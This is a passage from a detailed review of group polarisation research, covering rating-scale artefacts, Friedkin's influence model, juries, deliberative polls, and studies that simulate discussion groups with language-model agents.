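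A money scale still has a ceiling if the experimenter limits the stakes. In the football experiment by Gabbay and colleagues, every high-disagreement group included someone at the $7 limit, who might have wanted to bet more. But groups backing underdogs had the same limit and hardly raised their average bet, while groups backing favourites raised theirs substantially. The limit could explain this difference only if it hid much larger bets among the favourites' supporters. This is possible, since the experimenters did not ask what people would have bet without a limit, but there is no evidence for it.

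Turner's model also doesn't apply to the blackjack experiments of Blascovich and colleagues, in which players took more risk after just seeing other people's bets. Nor does it cover a 1976 experiment in which Baron and Roper had people discuss how far a light had moved in a dark room, after telling them that longer estimates were more socially desirable. But Turner doubts that experiment's validity, and warns that other statistical problems may affect these studies.

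One way to check for an effect of the rating scale is to see whether shifts follow the fall in spread. In Arima's study, opinions converged with or without consensus, but only the groups that reached consensus polarised. In these groups, the initial mean significantly predicted the shift, but Arima reported no significant effect of initial spread. Spread should have mattered too if convergence near the end of the scale had produced the shift. The average total was also close to the midpoint, which is some evidence against a ceiling, though participants could still have reached the end of the scale on individual statements.

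Random assignment alone does not solve the problem. If good arguments make people agree more, they will also increase how much the scale's ceiling distorts the mean. An experimenter could then conclude that good arguments polarise groups when the arguments only help members agree.

### Different numbers for the same opinions

A scale without limits or rounding can still affect the result, because researchers have to decide which numbers represent which opinions. Carpentras, Dinkelberg and Quayle (2020), in *A New Degree of Freedom for Opinion Dynamics Models*, give the example of one person who opposes Donald Trump and another who supports him. An averaging model predicts that they will meet halfway. On a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral, three equally legitimate ways of numbering the same two opinions lead to three different predictions:

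| Opponent | Supporter | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | Both end up in favour |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Both end up neutral |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Both end up against |

The problem arises because an ordinal scale has to preserve only the order of opinions, not the distances between them. Carpentras and colleagues cite a survey in which people rated common phrases from 0 (extremely negative) to 10 (extremely positive). They put "good" at 6.92 and "bad" at 2.60, so "bad" was further from the scale's midpoint. A questionnaire that codes these words as +1 and -1 treats them as equally strong.

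In one study's analysis and simulations, changing the scale could alter the number of camps that formed and change the final mean by up to 100%. The study also found that three models by Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause were the same model on different scales.

The football bets show how this can create a choice shift. Suppose that two equally cautious people are 50% and 70% sure of winning. Under Gabbay and colleagues' betting formula, the first person bets nothing. If the two agree on the average of their bets, which is half the second person's bet, there is no shift. If they instead agree on the average of their probabilities, 60%, each should bet only about 44% of what the second person bet, so the mean bet falls by an eighth. Friedkin's proof that equal influence leaves the mean unchanged therefore applies only to the scale on which people average their opinions, which may not be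 the one on the questionnaire.

### What the original answers could settle

Anyone with the full set of answers can compare the share of people at or above each point on the scale before and after the discussion. If the underlying mean shifted in the de Gaulle example, the share at +3 rises from 7% to 12%, the share at +2 or above rises from 29% to 39%, and the other shares rise too. The mean answer must then rise whatever numbers the researcher assigns to the answers, as long as the numbers keep them in order.

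If only the spread of opinions narrows, the share of people at +1 or above rises from 61% to 74%, but the share at +3 falls from 30% to 12%. Turner's explanation generally requires people to leave the end of the scale, so a rise in the share at +3 would count against it. A fall would not prove it right, because a group can converge and polarise at the same time.

An ordered probit model, which Turner recommends, estimates how far the underlying mean moved by finding the means and spreads that best fit the number of people who gave each answer. Two published averages are not enough to determine two means and two spreads, but the full set of answers on a seven-point scale provides six independent percentages before the discussion and six after. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) give a practical guide to fitting such models and warn that treating ordinal answers as metric can lead to serious errors.

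The analysis should also record who was in which group. Forty people who talked in ten groups are not forty independent cases, since one persuasive person can move a whole group. Turner found that the usual tests ignored both group membership and differences between questions, and so tended to exaggerate how certain the results were.

Even a good ordinal model depends on an assumption about how opinions are distributed beyond the last answer, where people with different views give the same response. It usually also depends on people using the answers in the same way before and after the discussion. If someone hears a real enthusiast and decides that "strongly agree" was too strong a description of their own view, their new answer will be counted as a change of opinion, even if their opinion has stayed the same.

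Averages and spreads also do not show who moved. *Deliberative Distortions?*, by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, measures the loss of variety and the movement of the mean separately, across 2,601 combinations of group and issue from organised citizens' discussions. This is better than measuring only one, but on a bounded scale the loss of variety can itself move the reported mean.

*Beyond Polarization* (2026) recommends tracking whether people change places when ranked by opinion, because two groups can end up equally spread out even if only one has reshuffled. Rankings don't depend on the distances between answers, but they cannot replace a measure of choice shift, because a whole group can become more extreme without anyone changing places.

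For new experiments, Turner and Smaldino recommend using both a rating scale and a continuous one, such as a slider. A slider largely removes the rounding, but it still has two ends. Experimenters also need to choose questions on which few people start near either end, and to publish every participant's answers.

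## What do the models say about boards, juries and citizens' meetings?

Real committees seldom ask members for their private answers before a meeting, so researchers usually have no initial mean from which to measure a shift. In a study of school boards, Friedkin used the influence model to estimate the missing answers.

### Who moves a school district

The study covered 267 people in five policy groups, each centred on one district's school board. Besides board members, the groups included district staff and local residents whom others had named as influential in the past year's decisions. Participants were about evenly divided between two ways of sharing money among schools: equal allocation, which gives each school money in proportion to its number of students, and compensatory allocation, which gives more to schools with poor academic results.

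Friedkin knew everyone's current preference, who discussed school business with whom, who sought whose advice and who were friends. He used these ties to estimate the weights in each influence network. The model normally calculates final opinions from initial ones, but Friedkin treated the current preferences as final and worked backwards to the initial preferences that would have produced them. This is possible only for people with a lot of influence, because the initial opinions of the others have almost no effect on the final ones.

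Only 31 people qualified. Of these, 22 were administrators in a district's central office, such as the superintendent, and only four sat on a school board. In the model, most board members' preferences came largely from other people's influence.

Friedkin then changed one influential person's initial preference at a time and recalculated where the whole group would end up. The table shows the results for a group in which 61% favoured equal allocation:

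| Influential member | Estimated initial preference | Support for equal allocation if this person had been indifferent | Support if this person had held the opposite view |
|---|---|---|---|
| School board member | Compensatory | 76% | 85% |
| Central-office administrator | Compensatory | 82% | 92% |
| Central-office administrator | Compensatory | 75% | 84% |
| Central-office administrator | Equal | 39% | 21% |
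| Central-office administrator | Equal | 21% | 6% |
| Community member | Equal | 53% | 44% |

Making a single administrator indifferent would have cut support for equal allocation from 61% to 21%. Each of the other four groups had someone whose indifference would have cut support to 10% or less. An even split of opinion in a district can therefore depend on a few powerful people who happen to disagree. But a senior job did not guarantee such power. In another group, making one central-office administrator indifferent would have cut support only from 67% to 66%.

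The exact percentages are less reliable. In the model, a person's contribution is their influence multiplied by their initial position, so a large effect can come from either. Some of the estimated positions are implausible. On a scale where zero means indifference, most were between 2 and 13 points from zero, but one administrator's was 267 points away. Working backwards from final opinions to initial positions magnifies small errors. If someone's initial position has a 2% weight in the others' final opinions, it must be 50 points further out to move those opinions by one point.

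The study also cannot test the influence model, because Friedkin chose the initial preferences to fit the final ones. It cannot show that a choice shift took place either, since nobody recorded opinions before the discussions. The weights may be too high if people make friends with those who already agree with them. Friedkin warns that changing one part of an influence network may change other parts. For example, colleagues might stop seeking advice from a superintendent who switched sides. A researcher could test the simulation by predicting how a district's opinions will change when an influential administrator leaves, then repeating the survey.

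### Dividing a whole budget

A school board also has to divide a budget among many purposes, where more for one means less for another. Friedkin, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2019) tested the influence model on such decisions in *Mathematical Structures in Group Decision-Making on Resource Allocation Distributions*. Undergraduates in groups of three or four privately chose an allocation, discussed the problem for up to 30 minutes and gave a final private answer. Each then divided 100 chips among the members to report how much each had influenced that answer, much as in the 2016 experiment.

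Averaging suits decisions about dividing a fixed total better than a median rule does. Suppose three committee members are dividing new posts among economics, political science and sociology. Each wants 60% for a different department and 20% for each of the others. The median share for every department is 20%, which leaves 40% of the posts unassigned. Weighted averages always add up to 100% if each member's weight is the same for every department. If the members have equal influence, each department gets a third. If the supporter of economics has half of the influence and the others a quarter each, economics gets 40% and the other departments 30% each. An averaging model therefore has to use the same weights to explain the movement in every department's share.

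The table shows how well the model did. A final answer counts as within the starting range if each of its parts lies between the lowest and highest figures group members first gave for that part.

| What people divided or set | People | Final answers within the starting range | Correlation of predicted and actual answers | Correlation of predicted and actual changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbohydrate, protein and fat in a diet, within given limits | 80 | 90% | 0.98 | 0.83 |
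| Upper and lower limits for three types of food | 80 | 85% | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Ideal shares of those three types of food | 80 | 93% | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Posts for three university departments | 118 | 89% | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| State tax revenue, in four categories | 118 | 86% | 0.95 | 0.81 |

The correlations with final answers are inflated. In the first problem, carbohydrates had to make up 45% to 65% of the diet and each of the other two nutrients at most 35%, so even a crude guess would correlate well with what people chose. The correlations with changes in people's answers are more informative. They are high, but they depend on what people reported after the discussion about their influences.

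The starting-range figures are a generous test of the model because a result can fall within the range without being a weighted average of the members' proposals. For example, if one person proposes shares of 50, 25 and 25 and another proposes 30, 35 and 35, a result of 40, 35 and 25 is within the range for every part, but no weighted average of the two proposals produces it. The answers outside the range, between 7% and 15% of the total, are impossible under the model if members voiced all their initial opinions. Friedkin and colleagues leave open whether any model can predict these answers.

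Thirty groups were given another problem, this time with a correct answer: how to divide a budget to get the best performance from a device. At first, 35% of the 104 participants were wrong, but the 27 groups that reached agreement all chose the right answer. Averaging right and wrong answers would normally produce another wrong one, so those who were wrong must have abandoned their answers completely. The model allows this if they give their own opinions no weight, but it does not explain why they deferred to the person who was right.

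These experiments extend the model to more realistic decisions, but they provide little evidence about group polarisation, because most budgets have no obvious neutral point and the correlations measure how well the model predicts individuals rather than the group's mean.

### Why juries raise damages

With mock juries, researchers can study a serious decision and record each juror's opinion beforehand. Sunstein and colleagues studied more than 500 mock juries, involving over 3,000 people eligible for jury service, and found that punitive awards exceeded the median award their jurors favoured before deliberating.

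Suppose that six jurors want to award $0.5 million, $0.5 million, $1 million, $1 million, $2 million and $4 million. The explanations predict different awards:

| How the jury reaches its award | Award |
|---|---|
| It adopts the median | $1.0 million |
| All jurors have equal influence | $1.5 million |
| The highest juror has half of the total influence, and the rest share the other half equally | $2.5 million |
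| The highest juror has all the influence | $4.0 million |

An award above the median is evidence against a median rule, but only an award above the mean, $1.5 million, requires unequal influence. Unequal influence can explain awards up to $4 million if the jurors who want high awards are the influential ones.

The persuasive advantage that Sunstein and colleagues see in arguments for higher awards could supply the link between influence and extremity that Friedkin's account lacks. Unlike lasting personal influence, this advantage would go to whoever wanted the higher award in a particular case. Researchers could tell the two apart by having the same jurors decide several cases. If influence belongs to particular people, a persuasive juror should pull the award down when they favour a low one.

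Another finding narrows the possibilities. Deliberation did not make erratic dollar awards more predictable, as one might hope, but less so. To see why this matters, suppose that one person in ten would award $10 million in a certain case and everyone else $1 million. If many juries of six heard the case, their awards would vary as follows:

| How the award is set | Average award | Standard deviation |
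|---|---|---|
| One juror decides alone | $1.9 million | $2.7 million |
| Median of six jurors | $1.1 million | $0.6 million |
| Average of six jurors | $1.9 million | $1.1 million |
| Highest of six jurors | $5.2 million | $4.5 million |

If a jury's award is the median or simple average of the awards its members favour, awards vary less between juries than between individual jurors. The same is true of a weighted average, provided that no juror has all the influence and that influence is unrelated to the size of the award a juror favours. If awards vary more between juries than between jurors, that is therefore a sign that high figures attract support because they are high.

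### Sunstein's warning

Sunstein (2000) argued in *Deliberative Trouble?* that people who talk mainly to those who already agree with them will become more extreme, whether or not they have good reason to. The risk should be greatest in groups that meet regularly and rarely hear opposing views. Sunstein saw such shifts as a danger to democracy as a whole.

The models give different predictions for groups that meet regularly. If members average their opinions, or if those with extreme views are more reluctant to move, the group stops shifting once its members agree. If members exchange arguments, the group stops shifting once everyone has heard every argument, unless members keep bringing new ones for the same side. If members learn from approval, a group that already agrees can keep growing more convinced until its members are as convinced as the model allows. Researchers could test these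 predictions by following like-minded groups over several meetings, but most experiments end after one.

Sunstein accepted that like-minded people may sometimes have good reason to meet separately. Low-status members tend to have the least influence in mixed groups, an instance of the unequal influence Friedkin described, so a separate meeting may be the only place where they can develop their views.

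In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) reported a Colorado experiment with 63 people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. They checked that participants had the political leanings expected of their city, then put them in groups, usually of six, with others from the same city. Each group tried to agree on a decision about each issue. The decisions were more extreme than the members' average opinion before discussion, and so were the members' anonymous answers afterwards. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010) reported in *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* that those answers also became more alike among participants from each city.

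If each group had six people, the experiment had only ten or eleven groups. Turner showed that agreement on a limited scale could reproduce most of the published results. The experiment also had no mixed groups, so it cannot show that mixing people would have prevented the shift.

US federal appeals courts, which usually decide cases in panels of three, provide a comparison from real decisions. According to Chicago Booth, Democratic appointees vote much more liberally on all-Democratic panels than on panels with at least one Republican appointee, and Republican appointees likewise vote much more conservatively on all-Republican panels than on mixed ones. But nobody knows how each judge would have voted alone, so like-minded judges may be pushing one another towards more extreme positions, or a single opponent may be restraining the other two.

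### Meetings that did not polarise

The political scientist James Fishkin has organised a different kind of meeting, the deliberative poll. A random sample of the public answers a questionnaire, receives balanced briefing material and discusses the issues in randomly assigned small groups with a moderator. Between discussions, the groups come together to question a panel of experts. At the end, participants answer the questionnaire again in private.

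Luskin and colleagues analysed 21 of these polls, with 5,736 participants in 372 groups. The group's mean moved towards the nearer end of the scale in only 45.4% of the 2,601 combinations of group and issue. On average, it moved 0.022 away from that end on a scale from 0 to 1. This would be about 0.13 points on a scale from -3 to +3, whereas the French students in 1969 moved 0.46 and 0.81 points away from neutral.

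Some of this slight moderation may be due to chance. A group that happens to start further from the middle than the rest of the sample will tend to come back towards it, especially when all the groups have heard the same experts.

Luskin and colleagues also used the polls to test whether influence follows social status. They checked whether groups moved towards the initial opinions of their male, better-educated or richer members, and found that they did so slightly less than half the time. Influence therefore did not regularly favour these members, contrary to what Sunstein's concern about low-status members would suggest, though individuals may still have had unequal influence for other reasons.

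Luskin and colleagues take the small shifts as a sign that people weighed the arguments on their merits. If group members had averaged their opinions with equal influence, the mean would also have stayed the same, but members would have moved much closer together. The standard deviation within groups fell by only 0.013 on average, about 5% of the 0.245 that Luskin and colleagues use as an example of moderate disagreement. So the participants either mostly kept their initial opinions or changed them in ways that largely cancelled out. Tracking changes of rank, as *Beyond Polarization* recommends, could help tell these cases apart.

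*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, by Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, reports a later poll in which more than 500 registered US voters met for a long weekend to discuss five national issues. A control group that did not attend was also surveyed, which helps to separate the effect of the meeting from that of the news. Among the participants, supporters of the two parties became less polarised in their policy opinions. This result concerns bi-polarisation, not choice shifts in the small groups.

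### A day on the federal budget

In *Ideology, Deliberation and Persuasion within Small Groups*, Esterling, Fung and Lee (2013) studied one-day meetings on the US budget deficit. Nearly 3,000 people attended in 19 cities in June 2010. The organisers randomly assigned them to tables of about ten, so some tables were more conservative or more liberal than others by chance. Participants read balanced material, and a moderator at each table encouraged everyone to speak. Participants rated six proposals, such as higher taxes on the rich and cuts in defence spending, on arrival and at the end of the day.

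The researchers' statistical model separated random changes in people's answers from two kinds of persuasion, a general move to the left or right and a change of mind about a particular proposal. People moved to the right at more conservative tables and to the left at more liberal ones. But conservatives did not respond more strongly than other people to conservative company, nor did liberals to liberal company, so the researchers concluded that the tables had not polarised.

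Their test looked for something more specific than group polarisation as defined here. They expected polarisation to show up as a curve, with each extra conservative at the table having a larger effect on other conservatives. What they found was closer to a straight line, which averaging predicts, but a table can polarise along a straight line too. Suppose that everyone at a table starts at +1, on a scale where positive numbers are conservative. The table compares two simple rules:

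| Rule for one person's movement | Others average +1 | Others average +2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 × (others' average − own opinion) | Stays at +1 | Moves to +1.3 |
| 0.3 × others' average | Moves to +1.3 | Moves to +1.6 |

Each extra point in the others' average adds 0.3 under both rules, but a table where everyone starts at +1 stays there under averaging and polarises under the other rule. Comparing each table's mean before and after the meeting would be a more direct test of which rule applies.

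Esterling and colleagues also found that people who thought the discussion was well informed were especially likely to accept proposals from the other side. This is consistent with people in mixed groups persuading each other through arguments, but people who have just changed their minds may also be more inclined to call a discussion informative.

### What made the difference?

The Colorado groups became more extreme, while the deliberative polls generally did not. Participants answered privately in both, so private answers cannot explain the difference. The polls also differed in having mixed groups, briefing material, experts and moderators, and in not requiring participants to agree. The effects of these differences are harder to separate.

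Sunstein attributes the lack of systematic polarisation in Fishkin's groups to their unusual setting, in which participants receive material with the competing claims on each issue. Such material should also matter under the argument-exchange formula. If a briefing paper had given the three councillors discussing a swimming pool six arguments for the pool and six against, their opinions would have moved from 0.33 to 0 before anyone spoke. When a study takes its first measure of opinions before people read the material, the change it records therefore combines the effects of reading and discussion.

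Moderators may matter because they reduce differences in influence. If everyone speaks and is listened to, Friedkin's formula predicts smaller shifts in both directions, not just less polarisation. To test this, researchers need a measure of who influenced whom that doesn't rely on people's memories. Westwood (2015), in *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, recorded who said what to whom at a deliberative event, and how good the arguments were. Such records could replace the chips in Friedkin's experiments, though people who hear many good arguments may also differ in other ways from people who hear few.

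Some evidence suggests that carefully organised discussion can prevent polarisation even in like-minded groups. In a Finnish experiment published in 2015, Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä organised moderated discussions of immigration in both like-minded and mixed groups, and the like-minded groups did not polarise.

Boards and juries must reach a joint decision, and this may be the most important difference between them and citizens' meetings. Arima found that private opinions polarised only in groups that reached consensus, and Luskin and colleagues accept that requiring a decision might alter the effects of deliberation. Their polls did not require one, so they are better evidence about citizens' meetings than about juries. An experiment could test the effect of requiring a decision by giving like-minded and mixed groups the same briefing and moderators, and asking only half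 the groups of each kind to agree on a decision.

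## Can language-model agents stand in for human groups?

An experiment that compares like-minded and mixed groups, with and without a required decision, needs hundreds of people. Some researchers now simulate the participants with language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text to continue the text they receive. For each group member, the researcher runs a copy of the model with a prompt that describes the issue and the person it should play. The copies read one another's messages, reply, and state their opinions. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, put the cost of three experiments on 771 simulated groups at about $980.

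### Rules written as sentences

In a rule-based simulation, the modeller writes down exactly how opinions change. In Friedkin's model, a group member with a susceptibility of 0.2 always puts 80% of the weight on their initial opinion. Language-model agents have no such formula. To make them conform, a modeller might add "You would rather not be the one holding the group up" to the prompt, but the effect depends on how the model responds to that sentence in each conversation. Agents can therefore produce arguments that the modeller never thought of, but the reasons their opinions changed are harder to identify.

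One solution is to infer the mechanism from the agents' behaviour. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) estimated how members of human and simulated groups revised their answers, and found that agents followed the other members' answers more closely than people did.

Another approach is to impose the mechanism of opinion change. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) gives each agent a numerical opinion and updates it by Friedkin and Johnsen's rule, so the language model only puts opinions into words and interprets other agents' words. Even then, the models distorted opinions when converting between numbers and words. GPT models exaggerated them in both directions, Llama shifted them all downwards, and Claude exaggerated negative ones.

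Such distortions can produce a shift that looks like group polarisation. Suppose four agents all hold an opinion of 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral. If each adopts what it hears, but hears every opinion as 10% further from neutral than the speaker meant, all four move to 0.61 after one round and about 0.66 after five. In the belief-layer simulations, uneven distortions built up until agents with no attachment to their initial opinions reached a confident but wrong consensus. The error stayed small when agents were attached to their initial opinions.

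### Five possible causes of polarisation

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, based a simulation on Moscovici and Zavalloni's experiment. Four agents started with ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from -3 to +3, discussed a question until they agreed, and then gave individual ratings again. The researchers used 24 configurations, each combining one of three language models with particular prompt wordings. They ran each configuration once as a baseline and once with each of five sentences added to every agent's profile.

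The baseline groups did not polarise. Their mean shift was -0.09 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero, whereas the French students' answers had moved away from neutral. The table shows how much each added sentence changed the shift:

| Proposed cause | What the sentence told each agent | Change in the shift | Speaking turns per discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | | | 2.5 |
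| Conformity pressure | It doesn't like to hold the group up | -0.23 | 2.3 |
| Persuasive arguments | It agrees more easily with arguments that are new to it | +0.19 | 2.3 |
| Value expression | It prefers saying what it thinks to meeting in the middle | +0.09 | 6.2 |
| Factual framing | The question is one of fact | -0.03 | 2.8 |
| Involvement | It cares about the question | -0.08 | 3.8 |

Liu and colleagues treated an effect as established if its 90% interval lay entirely on the predicted side of zero. Only conformity pressure met this standard, and no sentence reliably increased the shift. But the intervals calculated from the published figures are about -0.43 to -0.03 for conformity and -0.02 to +0.40 for persuasive arguments, so the evidence for the two is almost equally strong. With five independent tests, the chance that at least one would meet the standard by luck is also 23%. The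 study is better evidence that these agents don't polarise much than that conformity matters and new arguments don't.

The starting ratings were evenly spaced, so both equal influence and a median rule predict no shift. Stubborn extremism predicts that the whole group will end at +3, because a member who starts at the end of the scale never moves. The agents compromised, and their final mean was between 1 and 2 in 21 of the 24 baseline discussions. When they were encouraged to say what they really thought, their discussions were two and a half times as long, but their ratings still ended near the same middle value.

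These results are only weak evidence against persuasive arguments theory, because the added sentence made agents more receptive to new arguments but did not supply any. Liu and colleagues controlled the agents' ratings but not the arguments available to each agent. Because copies of one model have the same knowledge, the agents may have had no new arguments to exchange, like the four friends who all knew the same three arguments. A proper test would give the members of some groups identical arguments and the members of others different arguments for the same side.

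### Simulated and human groups compared

Zhu and colleagues compared agents with the participants in Joshua Kertzer and colleagues' 2022 study of foreign-policy decisions. That study included 406 groups of equals and 365 groups in which advisers reported to a leader. OpenAI's GPT-4o played every member of the simulated groups, and each member had a persona based on a real person's survey answers.

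The first of three tasks tested whether people take more risks when a choice is described in terms of lives lost instead of lives saved. The second tested whether deaths make people more likely to think that an adversary sank a ship on purpose. The third tested whether people like a trade proposal less if an adversary wrote it. Across these tasks and two kinds of group, the effect of changing the description was in the same direction for people and agents in five of six comparisons. When Zhu and colleagues also took statistical significance into account, people and agents matched in four of the six.

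These comparisons test how groups respond to different descriptions, not how opinions change during discussion, so agents could match people on all six and still show unrealistic choice shifts. The transcripts show more about discussion. In one group, four of the five agents at first preferred to save 200 of 600 people for certain, while the fifth preferred a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. The majority supported the safe option tentatively at first, then impatiently demanded that the group finalise it. Yet all five agents privately kept their initial preferences, so a vote would have shown no shift even though their language had become more extreme.

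Agents also changed their positions little in the other transcripts that Zhu and colleagues examined. Leaders seldom changed their judgments after hearing from advisers. In some groups of equals, final preferences were the same as in the first round, so the group's decision depended on whether the researchers applied a majority, median or unanimity rule. The prompts probably contributed to this by telling agents to stay in character, which in Friedkin's terms amounts to a high self-weight.

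The agents' final answers also differed from one another by more or less than people's did, depending on the task. The table gives the average variance within groups, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | People, groups of equals | Agents, groups of equals | People, groups with a leader | Agents, groups with a leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives lost or saved | 0.130 | 0.203 | 0.142 | 0.178 |
| Sinking of the ship | 0.037 | 0.021 | 0.036 | 0.015 |
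| Adversary's proposal | 0.042 | 0.013 | 0.042 | 0.012 |

Only 879 of 1,619 eligible pairs of human and simulated groups had complete, usable answers. In groups of equals, people who thought their group was unanimous reported the group's decision instead of their own preference, which may hide some human disagreement.

In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) compared 764 people with agents run on Llama 3.3, some of which had cautious, neutral or daring personas. Players in their game chose one of nine locations, with higher-numbered locations offering larger rewards but a greater risk of being caught by a predator. They chose first alone and then in pairs, with each pair's joint location set at the midpoint of its two choices.

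| | Average location alone | Average location in pairs | Choice shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.94 | 4.85 | -0.09 |
| Agents with personas | 5.48 | 5.63 | +0.15 |
| Agents without personas | 4.26 | 4.01 | -0.25 |

Both people and agents with personas moved towards their partners. The bolder partner gave way more among people, which shifted the average towards caution, whereas the more cautious partner gave way more among these agents, which shifted it towards risk. The shifts were small, and agents without personas moved towards caution as people did, so the prompt may have determined the direction. People also adjusted to their partner's latest move, but Okada and colleagues detected no such response in the agents with personas.

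### Moral judgments in pairs and threes

Groups of language models sometimes shift consistently. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, gave six models moral dilemmas, such as whether to push one person to their death to save five. Each model rated how acceptable the action was from 1 to 7, either alone or after a discussion among two or three copies of itself. Groups rated direct harm as more acceptable than single models did. The increase was significant for all six models, though for GPT-4.1 only in groups of three. Ratings did not change significantly when the harm was indirect, such as when it was caused by flipping a switch.

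The human benchmark comes from earlier experiments in which groups also accepted more harm for the greater good. In one, published in 2025, Marta Rokosz and colleagues attributed the human shift entirely to greater sensitivity to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues found a different pattern in each model. GPT-4.1, for instance, became more willing to break a moral rule when this brought the best outcome.

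The evidence for their explanation of the shift is weaker than the evidence for the shift itself. They report that discussion made the models more impartial overall, but no single model showed a significant increase in impartiality, and three showed a significant decrease. Most of the models did become more willing to cause harm as a means to an end.

This is a choice shift, but it is group polarisation only on dilemmas where the single models already leaned towards accepting the harm. Unequal influence is also an unlikely explanation, because the copies had no assigned differences of opinion. Writing about a dilemma at length may change a model's rating, much as thinking about an issue can make people more extreme. Researchers could test this by having a single copy write as much as a whole group does before it gives its rating.

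### Agreement without persuasion

When copies of the same model agree, they may not have influenced one another. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) recreated 100 human discussions of a logic puzzle in which people decide which of four cards they must turn over to test a rule. Each agent started with a real participant's initial answer. In the 45 groups where every person had spoken, 51% of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85% of simulated groups in a model's ordinary chat mode and 96% in its reasoning mode, where it works through a problem before replying.

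Shao then hid the agents' messages from one another. Agreement in chat mode fell from 87% to 31%, so those agents had been influencing each other. In reasoning mode it fell only from 100% to 91%, so most of these agents would have reached the same answer without seeing the messages. An experimenter who saw only their opinions before and after the discussion would have attributed their agreement to it.

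Built-in opinions can lead agents to agree on political and moral questions too. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave agents opposing positions and different facts about an issue. After three rounds, the majority's answer matched the same model's direct answer in 59% to 76% of cases. The questions had yes-or-no answers, so chance alone could produce a match about half the time, and the built-in opinion had only a partial influence on the outcome.

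Wan and colleagues also tracked facts whose omission could change how someone understands the issue. When GPT-4.1 agents discussed news stories and could all hear one another, 68% of these facts had disappeared from their statements by the third round. The loss was 72% when agents communicated through a branching network, and 19% when they wrote for the same number of rounds without interacting. Telling agents to be stubborn kept them disagreeing but did little to preserve the facts.

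Persuasive arguments theory assumes that discussion adds to the arguments each person considers. These agents considered fewer, at least in what they wrote. In that respect they resemble Mäs and Flache's forgetful agents more than people pooling their knowledge. However, the study had no human comparison, and people also leave out facts when they summarise a discussion.

The size of the group can reverse the direction of a shift. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, simulated a game in which pairs of agents choose between two words and score points if they match. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". Majority rule cannot explain this reversal, because it only amplifies the initial preference. The agents were matching words rather than discussing an issue,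 but the result suggests that findings from groups of four agents may not hold for groups of twelve.

### Prompts and familiar experiments

Small changes to a prompt can affect the results as much as the cause a researcher wants to study. In Liu and colleagues' polarisation study, the baseline shift was -0.09 overall but -0.44 with one wording of the agents' profiles. In another of their simulations, agents decided how much money to contribute to a shared project. Liu and colleagues tried 26 wordings of a profile sentence saying that the agent disliked ending up with less than others. About half of the wordings raised the share of agents who contributed, and the rest lowered it. Moving the sentence from the end of the profile to near the beginning changed its effect by about 11 percentage points.

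The wording of the task can also have unexpected effects. The agents judging the sinking of the ship repeatedly focused on the phrase "without further information" and called for more evidence, giving the deaths little weight. This may be why deaths did not significantly change the judgments of simulated groups of equals, although they did change those of human groups.

How readily agents change their answers seems to depend on the set-up. Zhu and colleagues' agents hardly changed their positions, but *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) found that agents in a number-guessing game kept changing their guesses after human players had settled on theirs. In large human groups, 19% of players never changed their guess, but no simulated group contained such a player. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) adapted the group-identity experiment by Abrams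 and colleagues and found that the models' conformity depended on who made up the majority. Most of that effect disappeared when the models reasoned step by step.

Models may also have learned the results of classic experiments from their training text. Zhu and colleagues' agents matched the human effect in every setting on only one task, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's famous 1981 problem of choosing between saving 200 people and gambling on saving all 600. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites a review in which only one of 53 studies had compared models and people on new scenarios. But familiarity does not guarantee the textbook result, since Liu and colleagues' agents failed to polarise in a simulation based on one of the best-known polarisation experiments.

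Shao's study shows how to test for memorised answers. Replacing the puzzle's letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern" left agreement in reasoning mode at 99%, but the share of groups that agreed on a wrong answer rose from 12% to 74%. Researchers could rewrite choice dilemmas in the same way, then test the new versions on people to check that they still produce risky and cautious shifts.

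### What researchers can still use them for

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) recommends against using language models as participants, but accepts them for brainstorming, pilot testing and refining materials. The group studies mostly support this advice. An experimenter could have caught the phrase "without further information" in a pilot with agents, then asked a few human volunteers whether they read it as the agents did.

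Agents can also help researchers choose which of many possible treatments to test on people. According to *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects in large sets of published experiments, but only 46% to 63% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. It often exaggerated effects and produced some that the original studies had not found. Explanations of group polarisation usually differ over interactions, such as whether new arguments matter more in like-minded groups, so agents are least reliable for the comparisons theorists most need. An experimenter also shouldn't drop a treatment because agents ignore it, as the sinking ship example shows.

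Simulated participants add little to the precision of a human experiment. When Zhu and colleagues combined agents' answers with a quarter of the available human data on individual decisions, the average error in the estimated effects fell only from about 0.086 to 0.085. When the human sample was unrepresentative, adding the agents' answers increased the average error.

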